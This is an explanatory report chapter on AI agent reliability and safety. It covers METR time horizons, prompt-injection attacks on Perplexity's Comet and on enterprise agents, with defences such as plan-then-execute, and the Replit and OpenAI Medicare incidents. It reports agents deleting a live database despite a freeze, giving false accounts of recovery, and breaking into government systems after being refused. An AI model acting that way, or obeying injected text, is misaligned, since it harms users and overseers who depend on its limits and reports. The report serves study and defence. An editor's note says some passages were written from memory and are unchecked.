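The p^n formula doesn't account for errors being fixed, which a person can do by stepping in. Correcting an agent once after it has misread the goal can keep hours of later work from being wasted. The finding therefore supports using agents for long tasks when someone is available to help, but gives much less support for leaving them alone overnight. An intervention may be a one-sentence answer or an hour of rework, so the share of tasks that needed help doesn't measure how much of the work people did.

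In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam uses company data to argue that benchmark horizons greatly exaggerate what agents can do in real research. By his account, agents reached 80 percent success on tasks of only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He says estimates based on METR's scale are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

Some of that difference comes from who does the task. METR's times are for skilled people who are new to a project, whereas an employee who knows the code might finish up to ten times as fast. A task that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes could therefore take two hours or more on METR's scale. Naam also raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and he compared it with horizons estimated from a general capability index rather than measured by METR. His exact multiples are doubtful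 for these reasons, but a tenfold difference in speed would not close the whole gap. The rest may well come from the messiness of real work, which benchmark designers try to remove.

### What software tasks leave out about office work

METR's tasks are self-contained, and their instructions include what the agent needs to know. Office work often depends on things nobody has written down. A clerk may remember that the bracket supplier always corrects its bills if she calls, or that the buyer who agreed to the higher price had no authority to do so. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can do what an experienced employee does in a day, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

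Scoring is another difference. A program can check whether repaired code passes its tests, but it can't easily check whether a letter to a supplier was tactful or whether the company should have paid the extra $300 to keep a good relationship. In METR's earlier research, agents did worse on messier tasks, and their scores dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic tests. Agents may be further from handling the dispute over the brackets than their time horizons on software tasks suggest, even if a person could settle it in an hour.

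The horizons are an equally poor guide to narrow agents. METR combines each model with a scaffold suited to software tasks, such as Claude Code or Codex. It doesn't test the model with an accounting system's tools, a company's refund policy or code that blocks an invalid payment. A specialised scaffold could make the model more reliable at its job, as Rodionov's did in the puzzle games. But an agent could also be less reliable if the vendor uses a cheaper model than those METR tests, or if customers' records are full of duplicates and scanned bills that the text-recognition service misreads.

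A long time horizon doesn't guarantee success on short tasks either, as Opus 4.6's failures on very easy ones show. A company that processes invoices should therefore measure how well its agent handles invoices.

### Why a short, bounded job can be reliable

Most of the deployed agents that Pan and colleagues surveyed ran for only a few steps at a time. One reason may be that shorter jobs have fewer steps that can go wrong.

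METR would not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because different people could work on them at the same time. If an agent handles each invoice correctly 99 percent of the time, the company should expect about ten errors in 1,000 invoices. If each invoice depended on the one before, the agent would have to get all 1,000 right, and the chance of that would be about 1 in 23,000. The Payables Agent can run all year without attempting a long task in METR's sense, as long as a mistake on one invoice doesn't affect the others. That would no longer hold if the agent reused a wrong supplier record for later bills.

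Checks at intervals can bring some of the same benefit to longer work. If the hundred-step task, with 99 percent accuracy at each step, is divided into ten stages of ten steps, each stage succeeds about 90 percent of the time. If the software can recognise a failed stage, undo it and let the agent try once more, the chance of passing a stage rises to about 99 percent, and the chance of completing all ten rises from 37 to 91 percent without any improvement in the model.

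The calculation holds only if a check detects the failure, the agent can undo the stage, and a second attempt has a fresh chance of success. An accounting program can easily test whether a draft's lines add up to the invoice total and delete the draft if they don't, but it can't recall an email it has sent to the supplier. Retrying also helps little with the kind of task an agent always fails.

Making tasks shorter may help less than expected. If Fithian is right that two-minute and thirty-minute software tasks are about equally hard for AI, splitting a thirty-minute task into fifteen pieces could lower the overall success rate, because the agent would have fifteen chances to fail at nearly the original rate. The gain comes from choosing pieces that the software can check and limiting what the agent can do in each.

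Some work can't be divided into such pieces. METR's example is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. A long negotiation with a supplier is similar, because each message depends on everything said before. Splitting the negotiation into several short runs would stop the agent from carrying earlier mistakes forward, but a later run might not know about a concession the supplier made in the first email.

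## Perplexity Comet and web pages that give an agent instructions

METR's tests measure the mistakes an agent makes by itself. An agent that reads web pages and email can also fail because somebody has written text to mislead it. Researchers have reported this weakness several times since 2025 in Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent. Its maker, Perplexity, is best known for an AI search engine.

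### An agent in the user's own browser

Comet's agent, called the Assistant, appears in a sidebar beside whatever page the user has open. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a law firm's account of a court case about Comet, describes how it carries out a request:

1. The user asks the Assistant to do something, such as buy a product.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the browser window on the user's own computer and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
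3. The servers send back instructions for moving through the website.
4. The browser follows them, and the Assistant takes further screenshots as the pages change.

Unlike OpenAI's first ChatGPT agent, Comet works in the browser the user already has open, with its existing logins. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, points out that the agent therefore has the user's full privileges on every site where they are logged in, which may include their bank, email and employer's systems. Chaikin and Sahib work for Brave, which makes a rival browser and was developing a similar agent.

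Staufer and colleagues placed Comet at L4 to L5 and found that it lacked the approval gates that ChatGPT Agent has. They also found no published safety evaluation of the agent and no sign of outside testing. Perplexity had hired a security firm to test Comet before launch, but the firm did not publish its results until February 2026, after the Index's cutoff.

### How a web page can give orders

When an agent reads a page, the scaffold adds the page's contents to the same input that holds the user's request. Developers can label the two parts and train the model to give the user's words more weight, but the model still receives both as one stream of text. A sentence on the page that looks like a request may therefore affect the model much as a real request would. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker puts such text in something the agent will read, and can make it invisible to people.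 This doesn't require access to the user's computer.

The consequences depend on what the software can do. Suppose the bill for the brackets contains a hidden statement that the buyer has approved the price of $8. If the clerk pastes the bill into a chatbot, she may get a wrong answer, but she can still check it against the order. An agent with access to the accounts might approve the bill on her authority before she sees anything. If the hidden text were an instruction to send the company's price list, an agent with access to her mail might send it, also on her authority.

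### Repeated reports about Comet

In April 2025, testers from Trail of Bits, the firm Perplexity hired, built several web pages that an attacker might control and asked the Assistant to summarise them. According to Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026), each attack made the Assistant send the user's Gmail messages to the attacker's server. One attack worked only because of accidental spelling mistakes, and when the testers corrected them, the Assistant recognised the message as fraudulent. A defence that depends on such details is hard to test, because if it stops one version of an attack, it may not stop another.

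Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, said the audit had helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch". But on 25 July 2025, Brave reported a closely related weakness. When a user asked the Assistant to summarise a Reddit page, a comment on that page could make it reveal the user's email address and a one-time login code, which let the attacker take over the user's Perplexity account. Perplexity made a first fix within two days, but Brave found it incomplete. On 13 August, Brave thought the problem was solved, and it published its findings a week later. After further tests, Chaikin and Sahib added that Perplexity still had not fully dealt with this kind of attack.

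Other reports followed in October. LayerX, a security company, showed that a single crafted link could give an attacker access to applications connected to Comet, according to Security Boulevard's *Report Details Security Weakness in Comet AI Browser from Perplexity* (2025). ActiveFence's *Perplexing* (2025) described attacks through hidden prompts, and Perplexity later raised its severity rating for that weakness. Chaikin and Sahib, in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, reported similar problems in several AI browsers and called them systemic. Willison (2025) could not tell from Brave's second post whether the companies had fixed the new weaknesses, and said he remained "deeply skeptical" of browser agents.

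Zenity (2026) announced in March that a calendar invitation could make the agent read files on the user's computer and send them to an attacker. The user only had to ask the agent to deal with the invitation, and the agent still returned the expected answer, so nothing seemed wrong. A related attack abused the agent's access to the password manager 1Password. Zenity Labs, the company's research group, had reported the file problem to Perplexity on 22 October 2025. Perplexity rated it critical and fixed it in a different way from the previous problem, by changing the code to block the agent from opening any local files. Zenity Labs confirmed on 13 February 2026 that the change worked.

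Like Salesforce's method of hiding a tool from the model, this block works even if the model tries to follow the attacker's instructions. It also prevents Comet's agent from opening local files for users who want it to. Perplexity could hardly block websites in the same way, because a browser agent's purpose is to use them.

Brave, Zenity, LayerX and ActiveFence have a commercial interest in publicising such problems, because they compete with Perplexity or sell security. They demonstrated the attacks themselves, so their reports don't show how often criminals have used such attacks. But Perplexity's fixes and severity ratings are good evidence that the weaknesses were real, and Trail of Bits found one of them while working for Perplexity.

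### Three conditions for stealing data

In 2025, Willison described three conditions that together let an attacker steal information through an agent:

- The agent can read private data.
- It also reads content that an outsider can write or change.
- It has some way to send information out.

An agent that meets only two of these three conditions is much safer against data theft. If it never reads outsiders' text, an attacker can't instruct it. If it has no private data, there is nothing to steal. If it can't send anything out, the data stays where it is. Comet met all three conditions in the attacks on Gmail: it could read the user's messages, the attacker had written the page, and the browser could send data to any web address.

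Brave's recommendations can be read as ways to break this combination. Chaikin and Sahib ask why a browser that is only summarising a Reddit discussion needs to open the user's email. They recommend a separate mode for agents that people can't enter by accident and that has as few permissions as the task allows. They would also require the user's consent immediately before the agent sends an email, whatever it had planned earlier. The first measure removes private data from most tasks. The second gives the user a chance to stop the agent from sending data out, though the experiments with approval prompts showed that the user may not notice what is wrong.

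The three conditions describe theft, but other kinds of harm can happen without all three. An agent that reads outsiders' text and can change records might enter a false bank account for a supplier without sending anything to anyone. Microsoft's Payables Agent has this risk because it reads invoices from strangers. A person has to approve its drafts, but could miss the false account if they don't compare the bank details.

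### Specialised agents also read strangers' text

Agents inside business software usually have fewer tools than a browser agent, and an administrator sets their permissions, which may reduce the risk. But business software contains a lot of text from outsiders, such as emails, support tickets and invoices, as well as the company's confidential records. Staufer and colleagues found that documented incidents were concentrated in browser agents, though their list of products with reported security concerns also includes ServiceNow's agents and Microsoft Copilot Studio.

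In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. An outsider could send an employee an ordinary-looking email containing instructions for Copilot. If the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal documents and follow the instructions. When the employee's software displayed the reply, it automatically loaded an image, which could send confidential information to the attacker without the employee clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the problem on its own servers and said it had not affected any customers.

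Copilot was only answering a question, so a system can meet the third condition without an email tool or any other obvious way to send data. A company that lists its agent's tools might miss this risk. The case also blurs the line between chatbots and agents, because displaying the reply was enough to cause harm. Such a system is as safe as people expect a chatbot to be only if the software around the model treats its output as plain text.

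ServiceNow makes software that companies use to handle IT faults and other internal requests. In November 2025, the security company AppOmni reported a weakness in how ServiceNow's agents work together. A person with few permissions could put instructions into a record. When an agent working for a more senior employee read the record, it could pass the task to another agent with more powerful tools. Because the agents used the senior employee's permissions, the second agent might copy or change data the first person was not allowed to see. AppOmni found that the default settings allowed agents to find each other and pass on tasks. ServiceNow replied that the system was working as designed, and clarified its documentation.

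Each of those agents might look safe when reviewed separately. An agent that sorts tickets reads untrusted text but can do little, while an agent that updates records can do more but may never read a stranger's message directly. Once they can call each other, an attacker has access to every action the group can take. A company therefore has to check the three conditions for all connected agents together. AppOmni recommended separating agents by task and requiring supervision for powerful ones.

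Developers can protect an agent by restricting what it can do after it reads a stranger's text, which is easier when they know what the agent is for. Building the agent into business software doesn't protect it.

### A guarantee and what it costs

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025) develop this argument in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees while those agents depend on current language models. A developer who knows the application can do better by assuming that the model will sometimes obey an attacker. Their main principle is that untrusted text an agent has read must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

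One of their six patterns is called plan-then-execute. The agent has to fix its list of actions before it reads anything from outside. For the bracket invoice, it would work like this:

1. The clerk asks the agent to compare the bill with the order and send her colleague in purchasing a summary.
2. The model writes a plan using only her request: read the bill, look up the order, write a summary, and email it to that colleague.
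3. The scaffold records the plan, including the colleague's address, and will not accept any additional tool calls.
4. The agent reads the bill. If the bill contains hidden instructions to send the price list to a stranger, the model may believe them, but the scaffold has no such step to run.
5. The agent completes the remaining steps and sends the summary to the address in the plan.

The guarantee covers which actions happen and, in this example, who receives the email, but not what the email contains. Hidden text in the bill could still make the summary wrong, and the colleague might approve the payment because of the error. The attack would then rely on a person acting on false information, which is also how a chatbot's false answer causes harm.

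The larger drawback is that the agent can no longer change its plan in response to what it finds. If the bill mentions a price rise agreed by email, the agent can't search the mailbox because that search wasn't in the plan, so the clerk would have to make a second request. This makes the agent more like a workflow. The company loses little if the task is a routine comparison, but it loses most of the reason for using an agent if the task is to find out why the supplier charged more.

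A general-purpose agent could also write a fixed plan for each request, so the pattern doesn't require a specialised product. But many general requests can't be planned without reading something first. If a user asks an agent to deal with everything in her inbox, the necessary actions depend on what strangers have written to her. The developer of an invoice agent can decide in advance that no invoice should ever cause an email to an outside address, but the developer of a general agent can't, because some user will want an invoice to trigger such an email.

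### Can anyone solve the problem?

Writing about its own browser's agent in December 2025, OpenAI said prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved and compared it to scams aimed at people. The same month, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) compared prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which a website runs a visitor's text as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately. Language models have no such separation, so the NCSC also thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and it advises developers to limit the damage a successful attack can do. In Zenity's announcement, chief technology officer Michael Bargury likewise calls the weakness behind the Comet attacks "an inherent vulnerability in agentic systems".

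Perplexity has tried to detect attacks before they reach the agent. Its BrowseSafe system caught 91 percent of attacks in tests, according to The Decoder, which doubted that such systems could protect users completely. The hardest attacks to detect were written to look like normal website content.

A 9 percent miss rate matters more when an attacker can keep trying. If ten different attacks each had a 9 percent chance of getting past the detector, independently of the others, the chance that at least one did would be about 61 percent (1 − 0.91^10). The chance of a successful theft could be lower, because the agent might still ignore an attack that the detector missed. One text on a popular page can also reach thousands of agents, and the attacker needs only some of them to obey it.

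### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Comet has also caused a dispute about whether an agent must tell a website what it is. Browsers normally send a "user-agent string", a line of text that identifies the software. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not allowed to use the Amazon store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law.

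Perplexity says its assistants work like human assistants, so a website has no right to treat them differently from the user. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports that the company called the lawsuit an attempt to protect advertising, since agents "don't have eyeballs" to see Amazon's ads. The comparison to a human assistant is persuasive about a customer's freedom to delegate shopping. It is weaker on security, because a human assistant is unlikely to hand over someone's email after reading a hidden comment.

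In March 2026, a district court temporarily barred Comet from Amazon's site. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban on 4 August. It held that the user had "accessed" Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help, and that Perplexity had not, because Perplexity's servers sent instructions to the user's computer and only that computer communicated with Amazon. Cooley notes that the outcome could differ for an agent with more autonomy, or for one whose developer's servers contact the website directly. An agent that runs on its developer's cloud computer may therefore have less protection than Comet.

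The judges also found Amazon's cybersecurity concerns unconvincing and its evidence of harm weak. But they were considering an assistant that did what its user asked, and it is less clear who has "accessed" an account when the assistant follows instructions that a stranger hid in a web page.

On 10 September, the appeals court rejected another attempt by Amazon to stop Perplexity, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. Amazon turned to contract claims, which the August ruling had left open. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

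Amazon had begun blocking Meta's Muse the evening before, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the product. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse could use passwords without seeing them. Amazon compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

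An agent can identify itself to websites. ChatGPT Agent does this by adding a digital signature to each request, which a website can check against a key that OpenAI publishes. Staufer and colleagues found no other product that did this. A shop could use signatures to set rules for agents or refuse them, but signatures would not stop prompt injection. A malicious site could even use them to show hostile text only to agents.

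On December 1, a federal judge dismissed parts of Amazon's amended lawsuit but allowed its claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed, according to *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026).

---

*Editor's note, to remove before publication: (1) The supplied pages did not cover Willison's three conditions, EchoLeak, the AppOmni report on ServiceNow, the "Design Patterns" paper, or the OpenAI and NCSC statements. I wrote those passages from memory, without markers, and they need checking against the originals. (2) Injection rates for 2026 models are missing because no supplied page gave them.*

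## Harm without an attacker at Replit and on a Medicare portal

The attacks on Comet depended on someone writing misleading text for the agent to read, but agents have also caused harm when nobody was trying to mislead them. In July 2025, a coding agent deleted a company's live database. In June 2026, an agent that OpenAI was training opened non-public files on an Australian government website.

### A database deleted during a freeze

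Replit is a service where people build and run software by describing what they want to an agent. On 12 July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, an online community for software entrepreneurs, blogged about using it (The Register, *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database*, 2025). The app he was building had a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025).

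Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission. SFist (2025) reports that one of the agent's rules was to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". He had also declared a "code and action freeze", which should have stopped all changes to the live system.

The agent could evidently still change the database during the freeze. According to Briefly's *Replit makes vibe-y promise to prevent vibe coding disasters*, Replit apps at the time used the same database for development and live data. An agent working on a new feature could therefore alter records that the app's users relied on. A complaint on SaaStr, Lemkin's company blog, was that Replit had no planning mode, so users could not discuss an idea with the agent without risking changes to live code.

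The events went roughly as follows:

1. By day eight of the project, Lemkin was complaining that the agent made unrequested changes, overwrote code and invented data. He had it write an apology, which he said contained lies or half-truths. Tom's Hardware reports that he still seemed positive about Replit at the end of the day.
2. The agent ran commands that deleted the live database.
3. Lemkin discovered the loss on day nine and questioned the agent. It confirmed that it had acted without permission, called this a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and said it had "panicked".
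4. The agent told him that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and got his data back, according to the software blogger Jack Vanlightly.

Most of this account comes from Lemkin's posts and screenshots, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on 20 July that the agent had deleted data from the production database. In his post, which NDTV reproduces, he called this "Unacceptable" and said it "should never be possible". He promised Lemkin a refund and said Replit would investigate.

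Lemkin also accused the agent of fabricating reports and user data to cover up the deletion. That claim rests on his own account. Language models often invent data they don't have, so the false records may not have been an attempt to hide anything.

The Stack, a technology news site, was less sympathetic to Lemkin. It pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already explained how to roll back an app, including its database. But SaaStr says the agent couldn't access Replit's documentation on backups, so it gave Lemkin the wrong advice when he most needed it.

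### What Replit changed

Within days, Masad announced that Replit had begun separating development databases from live ones, given the agent access to the documentation and started work on a planning mode. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* explains that the agent's changes now go to the development database, and the developer has to move them into the live one by hand.

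Replit's *Data recovery* now describes how to return a development database to a saved checkpoint and a live one to an earlier point in time. On the Core plan, the history for live databases goes back seven days. Users can also schedule daily backups, and they must type "restore" before Replit replaces the current data with an old copy.

Separating the development and production databases can inconvenience users. In a forum thread titled *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, one user understood the reasons for the separation but found it "a little annoying" and asked how to go back. Another suggested connecting the live app to the development database, which would bring back the original danger.

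It is hard to tell how well the changes have worked. In another thread, *Agent deleted data from a paying customer!*, a user reports that an agent deleted a customer's database twice, the second time after being told never to do it again. The post is undated and unverified. The user worried that the period for restoring the data would run out before Replit's support staff replied.

### An agent looking for the cost of skin medicines

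The Medicare case from 2026 has a much fuller record, partly because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it. In June, OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model, not intended for release, that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces much of the company's explanation. OpenAI gives such models research questions on many subjects so that they learn to find and analyse public information. This one had to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria.

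The range of subjects makes this a general-purpose agent, although its task resembled writing a deep research report. It was not a product, and no user was waiting for its answer. Its autonomy level was closest to L5, except that nobody seems to have been observing it.

The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a Services Australia portal where researchers look up Medicare statistics. The portal refused some of its requests. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports.

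According to OpenAI, the agent gained non-public access, ran commands, wrote files to the system, and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached anyone's medical records. The agent was still looking for the figure it had been asked to find, and OpenAI has reported no sign that anyone had planted instructions for it.

The Replit agent had the access needed to change the database, and only written instructions prohibited it from doing so. The Medicare agent did not have permission to open the files, but the portal's technical barriers failed to stop it.

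### Eighty-eight days before the portal closed

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the sequence of events from the released documents. The dates are in Australian time, so the intrusion is dated 19 June, though it was still 18 June in the United States.

| Date | Event | Days since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens non-public files | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
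| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |
| 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |

OpenAI found the intrusion while reviewing billions of past training and test runs. It had started the review after one of its agents escaped confinement during a security test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* describes that incident, in which an agent under test also acted outside its assigned scope.

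Most of the 88 days passed before anyone knew there was a problem. OpenAI also waited about four weeks after recording the incident to report it, a delay it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. OpenAI sent its report to an inbox for security tips from the public, which Services Australia checked once a day. The agency took another four days to confirm the weakness and close the portal.

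### What the inquiries found

On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in Sydney that the intrusion was "not super-sophisticated" and that the company's response "was not good enough", as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports. He thought OpenAI should have warned the agency sooner, even with incomplete information. He also agreed that the intrusion might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not sent its email.

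The known extent of the problem grew during the autumn. When the government announced the intrusion, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the agents' visits to three other government sites appeared "entirely normal". Four days later, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for unauthorised access to government websites. It disclosed that agents had used an exposed access key to query a health reporting system in Victoria, and that it was unclear how much of the information involved should have been accessible. By the hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five government sites.

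A rapid government review made 18 recommendations, which Albanese accepted on 10 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the government did not publish the review's findings. The public therefore still has no official explanation of why Services Australia failed to notice the intrusion. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported in September that the investigation was supposed to answer that question.

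The government plans to require AI companies to report such incidents and to create a regulator that can penalise them. It will also consider making it a crime for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by its model. The Australian Federal Police told parliament that it had not opened an investigation into OpenAI because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

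### Speed, and keeping tests away from live systems

Air Canada's chatbot caused a loss only after Jake Moffatt read its answer and bought the tickets. The Replit and Medicare agents did not need anybody to act on their output, so nobody had a chance to check it first. The Replit agent wrote that it had destroyed months of work in seconds, Analytics India Magazine reports. Lemkin could not have interrupted a command that fast, even if he had been watching.

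An approval gate would have paused the agent, though people who see many requests often approve harmful ones. Separating test systems from live ones is more dependable because it does not require anyone's attention. It would almost certainly have prevented Lemkin's loss, since the agent could have deleted only test data.

It might have prevented the Medicare intrusion too. OpenAI could have trained the model on stored copies of public web pages, though the model would have had less practice with the real internet. The company has since restricted network access and added controls to block live internet access.

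Such a barrier works only if someone sets it up correctly. In August 2026, Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's account of a security test run by an outside firm, Irregular. The test should have been isolated, but a configuration error connected it to the internet. The fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, which the model attacked.

### Backups can restore data but not secrecy

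Lemkin recovered because Replit had kept an earlier state of his project. A rollback discards all changes made after the saved point, which matters more for a busy company. If an online shop copies its data at midnight and an agent deletes the orders at 4 p.m., restoring the copy loses 16 hours of orders. Restoring the data to the minute before the deletion avoids most of that loss.

Backups help only if the agent can't delete them too and someone notices the damage before they expire. OpenAI took 54 days to discover the Medicare intrusion, so if that agent had quietly changed some figures, a seven-day backup history would no longer have held the correct ones.

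A backup would not have helped with the files the Medicare agent copied, because the agency still had its data and the harm was that someone else had it too. The agency could not make the files secret again, though it could replace any exposed passwords or keys.

### Borrowed permissions

An agent usually acts with permissions that a person or organisation obtained for their own use. Lemkin needed to change his live database, and his agent could change it too. A narrow credential, such as a login that can read live records but not delete them, would have protected the database whatever the model did. It would also have stopped the agent from doing some legitimate work, such as removing a duplicate record, unless Lemkin granted extra access for that job.

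In the Medicare case, OpenAI had no login to restrict, because the agent got in without one. Narrow credentials might have helped more on the Victorian site, where agents found an exposed access key. A key that could retrieve only published statistics would have been harmless, whoever found it. Website owners therefore have to limit what their keys can do even if they have never used an agent, since other people's agents may find them.

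### Logs that nobody reads

Lemkin noticed the deletion within about a day because he was using the app. Copying a file leaves nothing visibly missing, so somebody has to look for signs of it. OpenAI found the intrusion in its stored runs, and Services Australia's staff went through their own logs after the email arrived. Both organisations had records that could have helped, but nobody examined them in time, so better record-keeping alone would have made little difference.

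Examining them is expensive at OpenAI's scale. In October, the company was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, with AI models doing much of the reading. An automatic alert during the run would be more useful. According to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026), Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now has an alert for unexpected contact with the internet, and that it allowed the company to warn the New South Wales government about another improper access within 48 hours. If the Medicare agent had triggered such an alert, Services Australia might have learned of the intrusion in June.

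### An agent's account of its own mistakes

The Replit agent correctly admitted deleting the database, but it was wrong about the rollback. Its claim to have destroyed months of work also looks doubtful, because Lemkin was on the ninth day of the project, although he may have collected some of the data earlier. Its statement that it had "panicked" explains very little, because a model asked why it did something produces a plausible answer from the text available to it, which may not contain the real cause.

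The better course is to check records that the agent did not write and cannot edit. A database log would have shown which commands ran, and Replit's list of saved states that recovery was possible. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up data he could still restore.

Reports from the company that runs an agent can be wrong as well. OpenAI said in an email on 10 September that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. Eighteen days later, it publicly listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Further investigation may explain the difference, but during those 18 days Services Australia had less reason to replace its passwords and keys. The agency needed its own logs to check what OpenAI had told it.

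### People and scripts do this too

People deleted databases by mistake long before agents could. A tired engineer may type a command into the wrong window, or a script with a faulty condition may erase every customer's record instead of one. People have also stolen far more sensitive information than the Medicare agent reached. Cyprus Mail lists a 2022 breach at the health insurer Medibank that compromised personal and health claims data of about 9.7 million current and former customers.

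Much of what went wrong in these two cases is therefore familiar. Lemkin's app kept test and live data together, and the Medicare portal was an outdated system that the government now plans to replace. Engineers knew how to avoid both problems without any new theory of AI. For similar reasons, Albert Zomaya, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, argues in Scimex that the phrase "going rogue" wrongly suggests a system has its own motive.

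An ordinary script, however, does what its programmer wrote. A script that requests a statistic and is refused will normally stop or retry. The Medicare agent looked for another way in, although nobody had written that step and its developer did not want it.

A human researcher might also have tried to get around the refusal, but she would probably have known that breaking into a government system could end her career or lead to a criminal charge. Those consequences don't deter an agent in the same way, so deterrence has to target the people who build and run it. This is why the criminal offence Australia is considering would apply to the company.

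A model can also make mistakes on a larger scale than one careless employee, because a developer can run it in a huge number of tasks at once, most of which nobody will ever look at.

### Why incidents do not give a failure rate

Neither case shows how often agents cause harm without an attacker. Twenty known deletions would be a rate of one in a thousand over 20,000 sessions, but one in a million over 20 million. Replit's critics knew about the deletion but not how many other sessions with access to live data had ended without trouble.

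OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, and by October the company had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents. Dividing the second number by the first would give a misleading incident rate, because several runs may have affected the same organisation, many runs may never have given the agent an opportunity to do harm, and the review was still going on. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had searched hundreds of millions of records without finding a similar case on an Australian site, but that result depends on how well its search could detect one.

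The list of known incidents is also incomplete. Lemkin had an audience and posted about his loss, while another customer might have restored the data and said nothing. The Medicare intrusion became public only because OpenAI searched its own records and reported what it found. Mandatory reporting would make the list more complete, but regulators would also need the number of comparable runs to calculate an incident rate.
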